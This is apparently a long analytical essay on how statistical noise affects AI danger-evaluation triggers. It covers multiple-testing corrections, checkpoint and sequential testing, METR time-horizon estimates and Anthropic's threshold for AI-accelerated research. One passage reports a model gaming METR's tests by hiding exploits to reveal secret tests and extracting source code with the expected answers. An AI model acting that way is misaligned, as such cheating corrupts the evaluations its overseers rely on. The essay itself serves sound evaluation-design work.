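Developers don't always need this wider margin. The FDA points out that a drug which must succeed on every measure needs no correction, because only one combination of results leads to approval. Similarly, if a developer releases a model only when all ten tests clear it, a model that is dangerous in one respect has at most a 5% chance of release, because it must pass the test for that danger whatever happens on the other nine. This rule does cause more false trips. Developers need the wider margin when each test controls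 its own precaution. Without it, a model at the danger level on all ten tests would have a 40% chance of missing at least one precaution it needs.

The Holm method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but fails fewer safe models. It sorts the results of *m* tests from strongest to weakest, compares the chance of the strongest with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Suppose a model passes 34, 39 and 41 of 100 tasks on tests for three dangers, all with a danger level of 50%. A model at the danger level would score that low 0.09%, 1.8% and 4.4% of the time. Bonferroni requires less than 1.67% on each test, so it clears the model only on the first. Holm's limits are 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, so it clears the model on all three.

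Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from the Simes method, which in its basic form tests one joint claim. The basic method sorts the results in the same way but compares them with 5%/*m*, 2 × 5%/*m* and so on, and rejects the claim if any result is below its limit. If the claim is that the model is dangerous in all *m* respects, rejecting it shows only that at least one danger is absent, which isn't enough to release the model. The basic method also requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation, whereas Bonferroni and Holm work with any correlation.

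### Testing at successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend across the checkpoints before it.

Suppose a model's true score rises by 2 points from each checkpoint to the next, starting at 30% and reaching the danger level of 50%, and each checkpoint is tested on 100 new tasks. One developer pauses at the first score of 42% or more, while another pauses only after two such scores in a row.

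| Rule | Average true score at the pause | Training runs that reach 50% without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| First score at or above 42% | 39.8% | 0.1% |
| Two in a row | 45.0% | 11% |

The first rule pauses training early because every checkpoint is another chance for random error to push the score over the trigger. If the developer tests twice as often, at every 1-point rise, the average pause comes earlier, at 37.9%. The confirmation rule prevents many of these early pauses, but it lets one training run in nine reach the danger level. A developer who wants confirmation should lower the trigger or retest the same checkpoint before training continues.

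The 0.1% figure depends on using new tasks each time. If every checkpoint attempts the same 100 tasks and they happen to be unusually hard for this model, all its scores will be too low. In the extreme case where all the error comes from the choice of tasks, the chance of a miss stays at 4% even after ten earlier tests.

Small changes in the model during training also add some noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model's scores on a science test varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. That is small compared with the 5-point standard error of a 100-task test, but some tests are much less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, says its developers dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between favouring the more common answer and the less common one.

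Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores over checkpoints consistently improved predictions about larger models. In the example above, the average of the last two scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, but it lags the model's current ability by 1 point. Allowing for both puts the trigger at about 43%, with a 5% chance of missing the model at the 50% checkpoint. Averaging the two scores is better than requiring both to reach the trigger. *MaP* (2025) instead averages the checkpoints' parameters. If the noise in those parameters is independent across checkpoints, averaging *N* checkpoints divides its variance by *N*. The merged model is the right one to test only if the developer plans to release it.

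### Sequential testing

The sequential probability ratio test is designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. Suppose again that the model's true score is either 50% (dangerous) or 40% (safe). The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous, divided by their probability if it is safe.

The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1.25 and each failure by 0.83, as in the earlier calculation of odds. With both risks set at 5%, the evaluators stop testing and pause development if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or clear the model if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise they give the model another task. Fourteen passes in a row would be enough to pause development, and 17 failures in a row would be enough to clear the model.

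The bounds follow from the definition of the ratio. Any set of results that ends at the lower bound is at least 19 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If safe models end there 95% of the time, dangerous models can end there at most 95%/19 = 5% of the time.

In this example, the test needs about 130 tasks on average if the true score is 40% or 50%, compared with 271 for a fixed-length test. If the true score is 45%, the evidence favours neither possibility, so the average rises to about 210 tasks and some tests run much longer. Evaluators should therefore set a maximum number of tasks and treat an undecided result as a trip. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates a similar saving for a test of whether an AI agent still succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent does, the test takes about 52 trials on average instead of a fixed 109.

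A rough calculation for rare successes gives a reduction in trials close to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's figure of up to 40%. If a dangerous model succeeds 1% of the time and a safe one 0.1%, each failure lowers the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe by 0.9%, while each success multiplies it by ten. Clearing a model takes 326 trials if none succeeds, and each success adds about 254. A safe model needs about 390 trials on average, 37% fewer than the 628 in the fixed test that allows two successes.

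The guarantee requires independent trials. If tasks come in families or one harsh grader marks every answer, the ratio moves further than the evidence justifies. The tasks should also come in random order, since a test that started with the hardest ones could clear a dangerous model before reaching the rest. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, describes "anytime-valid" methods that let evaluators check after every result, and notes that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule.

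### Retesting after a trip

When a safe model with a true score of 40% trips the alarm on the 100-task test, its score averages about 45%, and it will probably score lower if the developer tests it again. But clearing models that don't trip the alarm the second time would roughly double the risk of missing one that has crossed the danger threshold.

A rule fixed in advance can allow a retest without this extra risk. For example, the developer could run 100 new tasks whenever a model passes at least 40 of the first 100, and then pause if the model passed at least 88 of the 200. This rule misses a model at the danger level 4.8% of the time, about the same as the single test. For a model with a true pass rate of 40%, the rate of false trips falls from 38% to 13%.

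Without such a rule, evaluators can keep testing until they get the answer they want. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, uses the term "optional stopping" for one form of this, in which a test is extended because it has not yet produced the required result. In AI development, a team might rerun a test after a worrying result, find a fault in the first run and report only the second. The fault may be real, but if nobody looks for faults in the reassuring runs, the reported scores will be too low.

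If the trigger is 42% and a developer reports only the lowest score from a set of independent tests, the chance of missing a model at the danger level rises quickly with the number of tests.

| Tests run | Chance that the lowest score is below 42% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 14 | 47% |

With 14 tests, the 8-point margin gives no more protection than a single test with the trigger at 50%. If the developer always reports the lowest of five scores, the margin must be 11.6 points to keep the risk at 5%. Readers can't calculate that margin unless they know the developer ran five tests.

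*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training language models, shows how large this effect can be. The developers had been choosing the best checkpoint using 36 questions, and the top scores fell by 7 to 11 points when they measured again with 500 samples. They wanted high scores, but the same kind of luck would help a developer looking for a low score on a danger test.

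Corrections for many comparisons also fail if they leave out unreported tests. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published comparison of nine models on a 14,042-question knowledge test and applied the Holm method to all 36 possible pairs, including those the ranking did not highlight. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. For a danger test, the equivalent is for the developer to log every run, including abandoned ones, record the reason for discarding any result, and set a limit on retests before seeing the first score.

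## How wide is the margin when capability is measured by length of task?

The triggers so far have been percentages of tasks passed, which mean little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. METR instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person four hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person, and the horizon isn't the time it can work unattended.

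A policy could use a model's time horizon directly, for example by requiring a pause once a model can do 16-hour software tasks. But the estimates are imprecise. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote the note had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

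### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The current set has 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying experienced professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

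The model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The fit finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

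To calculate the confidence interval, METR's software draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Because each sample can include or omit whole families, the interval accounts for similar results on related tasks as well as variation between runs.

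Most of the error comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. Running the same tasks more times therefore can't narrow the interval much.

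### Why the error grows for the best models

A curve is easiest to place when many tasks lie on both sides of its midpoint, but for the best models, the tasks on the longer side have run out. Figures in a March 2026 METR analysis imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together with the 12-hour figure, this determines the whole curve and gives a *β* of about 0.6.

| Length of task | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds, on the fitted curve |
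|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours (the longest tasks) | 37% |
| About 120 hours | 20% |

The suite has no tasks so long that the model nearly always fails them, which means the right-hand side of the curve is mostly extrapolated from results on shorter tasks.

The curve is also shallow near its midpoint, where doubling the task length lowers the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points. A 10-point error in the measured pass rate therefore changes the horizon by a factor of two. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. If the 19 tasks were independent, a pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points, equivalent to slightly more than one doubling of the horizon.

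With so few long tasks, a handful can determine the result. About 15% of the suite is public. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, five tasks in which the model has to optimise AI systems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and on two others the success rate rose from 25% to 86% and 100%.

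That pattern could mean the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also good at optimisation tasks in general. METR attributes the pattern to the ordinary noise of a small sample, which seems the most likely explanation.

### The newest estimates

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software industry, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting the trend. A result above 16 hours shows that a model is very capable, but it is too unreliable to use as a measurement for a trigger.

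When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The resampling cannot account for uncertainty about which passes are real.

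In September, METR (2026) used just five difficult tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and did not set out to check any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the chart had ended with Mythos in May. METR still studies time horizons, and its November update on how well models can do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix of diagnostics for them.

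Longer tasks would solve much of the problem, but they are hard to make. A skilled person has to spend days on each one, and several people have to do so if the measured time is to be reliable. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in March that horizons on such software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that METR could create enough tasks to measure them. She also wonders whether the time one person needs is still a good measure of difficulty for projects that take months, since these can usually be split among several people.

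### From hours to months

Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so their errors can also be measured in doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. Natural 20, a newsletter, put the doubling time in early 2026 at about four months. At a doubling every 4.3 months, the interval spans about 16 months of progress. At METR's January estimate of the long-run pace, a doubling every six to seven months, it spans about two years.

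The interval for Opus 4.5 is almost as wide, at 3.5 doublings. Intervals for earlier models extended about a factor of two in each direction. That is two doublings in all, or about nine months at the faster pace.

A margin against missed crossings only has to cover the part of the interval above the estimate. For the best models, that is the longer part. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and the interval extends 2.5 doublings above it, to 66 hours, but only 1.2 doublings below it.

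If errors measured in doublings roughly follow a bell curve, a developer who accepts a 5% risk of missing a crossing can shrink the upper half of the 95% confidence interval to 84% of its length (1.645/1.96). For Opus 4.6 this gives a margin of 2.07 doublings, a factor of 4.2. If the danger level were a true horizon of 50 hours, the trigger would therefore have to be a measured horizon of 12 hours.

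The table repeats the calculation for three levels of precision, with a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the danger level.

| Precision of the estimate | Danger level | Trigger | Margin in doublings | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models (a factor of 2 each way) | 4 hours | 2 hours 14 minutes | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| As for Opus 4.5 | 16 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| As for Opus 4.6 | 50 hours | 12 hours | 2.07 | 8.9 |

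The months assume a doubling every 4.3 months. At 6.5 months, they become about 5, 11 and 13.

A developer who adopted the last row would pause for many harmless models. False trips would also be held to 5%, but only for models whose true horizon is 6 hours or less. Between 6 and 50 hours, the developer can't reliably use the test to tell safe models from dangerous ones. At the faster pace, a developer's models would take 13 months to cross that range.

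Progress also comes in jumps. The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 1.3 doublings apart, which is more than the margin in the first row. A developer whose latest model measured just below the trigger could find that the next one was already past the danger level. With the margin, the developer would still catch that model, but would not get 3.6 months of warning. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so testing would also use up some of any warning time.

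This calculation does not work for danger levels much above 50 hours. If the danger level were 167 hours, about a month of work, even an estimate as precise as the one for Opus 4.6 would put the trigger at 40 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. With the current tasks, the only cautious rule would be to treat any result above 16 hours as crossing the trigger. At the faster pace, that would mean acting more than a year before models reach the danger level.

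Choosing a different success rate doesn't avoid the problem. An attacker who can retry may care more about the 20% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds one time in five, but for Opus 4.6 that is about 120 hours, four times the longest task in the suite. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each band of length. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

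### Choices in the analysis

Before 3 March 2026, METR's fit contained a mistake. The software penalized steep curves (regularization, a common technique to avoid fitting noise) so heavily that all the curves were too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so METR overestimated their horizons. Correcting this lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Natural 20 had reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval reaching 98 hours. The corrected figures are 12 and 66 hours.

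METR then looked for other choices that could matter as much. The table converts their effects into months, assuming the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis posted in November.

| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the penalty | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.4 |
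| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.7 |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3.2 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | 0.7–1.0 |
| Adjusting for noise in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | 25–40% lower | 1.8–3.2 |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.5–2.4 |

METR notes that reasonable choices of analysis generally keep the estimate inside its confidence interval, and considers the choice of tasks the larger source of uncertainty. This is less reassuring for a trigger than for the chart, because a developer who picked the analysis after seeing the result could gain or lose about three months. The policy would have to specify the task version, the curve and the human times in advance.

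Because of the choice of curve, a model could drop below a trigger by becoming more reliable at trivial tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show it passing every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and push the 50% point further out.

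Giving all models the same steepness reduces this problem. METR found that this version best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beat METR's usual curve on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, then improved on it by allowing a curved relation between task length and difficulty.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which would make its horizon estimates for the best models too high.

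METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave the 25–40% reduction. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, and the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. The 14% covers errors that differ from task to task. If all the recorded times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, or about five months. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but counting them would lengthen the task times and raise the horizons.

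A shared error of this kind does less harm if the experts who set the danger level estimate task times by METR's convention. METR's times are for people new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who knows the code would often be faster. If an expert instead thought of a dangerous project as "two days' work" for an experienced team, the trigger would be wrong even if the horizon were measured perfectly.

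### Can the data tell one growth curve from another?

The conversion into months also depends on how horizons grow. One objection to METR's chart is that its data can't distinguish steady doubling from growth that is about to slow down or speed up.

Suppose growth in horizons slows, following an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 hours. When steady doubling would have brought the horizon to 1 hour, the S-curve would be only 1% lower. When steady doubling would have reached 16 hours, the highest value METR now considers reliable, the S-curve would be 14% lower. Errors of a factor of two or more would hide that difference completely, even though one curve levels off and the other keeps doubling.

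METR replies that it compared steady doubling with straight-line growth and with a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, on models released from 2019 to March 2025. Steady doubling fitted much better than either. METR rejects the S-curve because nothing in the data shows growth slowing, and because small changes in the data give very different ceilings when only the early part of such a curve is fitted.

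The reply is convincing about the past, but it doesn't resolve much of the objection about the future, because nobody can rule out a ceiling if nobody can estimate where it is. METR is similarly cautious about accelerating growth in its January note. It cites a forecasting model by the AI Futures project in which a single parameter, for how the difficulty of each further doubling changes, can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. METR says there is little data to set that parameter.

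The average doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% under every variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR explains that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even fairly large errors in the human times barely change the trend line's slope. But both analyses allow that most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and a consistent error in those estimates could have made the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also distort the trend, and has asked METR for the data to check.

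Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling represents the same gain in ability, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. In their reanalysis, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to rule out similar difficulty plateaus among tasks longer than 30 hours. If a danger level fell at the far end of one, a model could cross several doublings with only a small gain in ability, leaving the developer far less time than the margin implied.

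The trigger in hours depends only on the test's error, but the warning time it provides depends on how fast horizons grow. If horizons began to double every two months, the 12-hour trigger for a 50-hour danger level would be reached about four months before that level instead of nine.

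## How noisy is a trigger set on the speed of AI progress?

Anthropic has made the speed of AI progress itself a threshold. Speed is harder to measure than ability because evaluators have to subtract one noisy score from another and divide by the time between the two models. When that time is short, a small error in either score becomes a large error in the speed.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

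Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the research that produces the next models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for this risk. The company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

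"Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. A year would then bring two years' progress at the earlier rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified in an April note that doubling the productivity of its researchers would not count.

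The new rate of AI progress has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three model generations.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark (a standard test that many models take) can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

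score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how steeply scores rise with capability. METR's time horizons use the same S-shaped curve, but with difficulty measured in human working time. Here the software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once. Not every model has to take every benchmark. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took some of each one's tests.

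Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced the company's own version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130 points.

Most of the benchmarks are easy for the newest models, which makes those models' index scores less certain. A rise from 95% to 97% on a benchmark changes a model's implied capability more than six times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%, because the curve relating capability to benchmark results is nearly flat close to a perfect score. Ordinary noise in a benchmark result therefore has a much larger effect on the index there.

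To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's best score across its settings for reasoning and effort, and drops any model that does not beat all the earlier ones. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The danger level is a ratio of 2.

Keeping only the record-setting models favours lucky scores, because models with overestimated scores stay in the trend and those with underestimated scores may drop out. This would affect both slopes, but probably the later one more, since the newest scores are the noisiest.

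### Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic tried placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the same data could put the company's progress below or above the danger level, depending on the breakpoint. If the break falls at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends almost entirely on the difference between two scores.

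Anthropic also tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It repeated the fit at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The trend still bent upward at Mythos Preview, but the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has a more disciplined way to choose a breakpoint. It compares seven shapes of trend, one of which allows a single breakpoint, and uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to determine whether to include it. Without the penalty, a rule that searched for the best-fitting break would often find one in a steady but noisy trend. A developer could adopt a rule with this penalty before seeing a new model's score.

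Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. It gave four reasons why the bend did not show that AI had doubled the pace of progress:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, and says nothing about how much Mythos Preview will help to build its successors.
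- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It estimated that a doubling by this route would take about ten times as much uplift.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic keeps the details of the research confidential. METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated their productivity gains, which would strengthen Anthropic's case. The point about timing is true, but it is a reason to act earlier, because even a perfectly measured slope would show the acceleration only after the models that caused it had been in use for some time.

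All four reasons concern the cause of the acceleration, so they don't depend on whether the ratio was 1.86 or 4.3. Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule acceleration out, because if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have doubled its speed. That use needs a margin below 2.

### How large is the error of a slope?

The published error of an AECI score gives a first estimate of the trigger's noise. Anthropic reported a score of 161.98 points for Claude Mythos 5.1, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 2.8 points.

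Suppose two models half a year apart each have an independent error of this size. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.8, or 4.0 points. Dividing by half a year gives a standard error of 7.9 points a year for the rate of improvement. Judging by METR's later figures, Anthropic's models used to improve by about 15 points a year, so the error is more than half of that rate.

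A doubled pace would be 30 points a year. Even if the developer knew the old pace exactly, limiting the chance of missing a doubling to 5% would require setting the trigger 1.645 × 7.9 = 13 points lower, at 17. A developer whose progress had not sped up at all would set off that trigger 40% of the time.

With more than two models, the usual method fits a line by least squares, and the standard error of its slope is

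*σ*/√(Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²),

where *σ* is the standard error of each score, *t*ᵢ the date of each model in years and *t̄* the average date. The table gives the result in points a year for *σ* = 2.8 and evenly spaced models.

| Models | Over 6 months | Over 1 year | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Waiting longer between measurements reduces the error far more than adding models does. Doubling the period halves the error, while adding a third model halfway through doesn't reduce it at all. But waiting also delays the precautions, and if the pace of progress really has doubled, AI advances as much in a year of waiting as it used to in two.

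The models share many benchmarks, so part of the error cancels, as it does when two models answer the same questions. If the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the slope's error is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 would lower the error from 7.9 points to 5.6, and 0.8 would lower it to 3.5.

Only some of the error cancels, because different benchmarks determine the old and new scores. A benchmark that an old model half passes may be too easy to tell two new models apart. Anthropic lists *n* = 97 beside the score for Mythos 5 and *n* = 46 beside the score for Mythos 5.1. These are probably the numbers of benchmarks, in which case more than half of those used for Mythos 5 had no direct effect on the Mythos 5.1 score.

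An error that stretches the whole scale evenly would not affect the ratio, because both slopes would grow by the same proportion. Stretching only the top of the scale would raise the later slope but not the earlier one. Anthropic also has the fewest benchmarks at the top of the scale.

The formula leaves out the scatter of models around their trend. This scatter would exist even if the index measured every model perfectly, because some models are larger than others or benefit from an unusually good idea. Evaluators can estimate it only from the few models available, so they need a larger multiplier. For a 5% risk, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.94 when the slope is fitted to eight models, 2.35 with five, and 6.3 with three. Two models always lie exactly on a line, so they give no information about scatter.

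The old pace also has an error, which counts more heavily because the policy doubles the old pace. Suppose the developer measures the old pace from eight models over two years, with an error of 1.5 points, and the new pace from five models over one year, with an error of 3.5 points. If the trigger were set at a measured ratio of 1.5, the developer would miss a true doubling about 4% of the time and trip the trigger falsely about 4% of the time when the pace had not changed. This test is usable, but it requires a year of data after the acceleration begins, and scatter around the trend would make it less accurate.

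Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate makes a speedup look smaller than it is. Suppose the true pace was always 15 points a year, and the developer measures it over three separate one-year stretches, each with an error of 4 points. The fastest stretch will appear to be about 18 points a year on average, because the developer picks the one with the largest upward error. A true doubling to 30 would then look like an increase of only 1.6 times. The developer could avoid this bias by fitting one line to all three years.

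### Was it a jump or a faster trend?

By September, Anthropic had scores for three more leading models: 159.46 for Mythos 5, 160.73 for Opus 5 and 161.98 for Mythos 5.1. Each gap is about 1.3 points, less than half the standard error of a single score. Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old trend line as other recent Mythos models, so Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event". On this reading, the trend line moved up once, and progress then continued at its old pace.

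A one-time jump can look like acceleration for many months. Suppose models improve by a steady 15 points a year, except that one model jumps an extra 6 points. The table gives the slope, in points a year, from the last model before the jump to the latest model, and compares it with a true doubling of the rate.

| Time between the two models | After a 6-point jump | After a true doubling | Standard error |
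|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51 | 30 | 24 |
| 6 months | 27 | 30 | 7.9 |
| 1 year | 21 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 18 | 30 | 2.0 |

After six months, the two explanations predict almost the same slope. After a year, their predictions are 9 points apart, a little over two standard errors. Anthropic made its judgment in September, about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model before the jump. A one-time jump was a reasonable reading, but the scores could not rule out a doubling.

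Two months later, METR reached a different conclusion from a longer series of scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

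The upper end of that interval is 1.47 times the estimate. If the error follows a bell curve in proportional terms, as the last section assumed for time horizons, keeping the risk of a missed crossing to 5% requires a margin of a factor of 1.39. The trigger for a doubling would then be a measured ratio of about 1.4. METR's estimate of 1.9 is well above that, so a developer who allowed for noise would already have treated progress as doubled.

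The choice of analysis matters as much as the random error. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

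dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different groups of models and trend lines. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, which at 1.9 times the old pace implies an old pace of about 15. In dprkay's view, METR's evidence does rule out a jump alone. But a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well. The policy would treat that as below the threshold, although the scores can't clearly separate it from a doubling.

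Even a real acceleration may have little to do with automated research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its usual trend would predict, in which case the pace could fall back later. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models for internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025.

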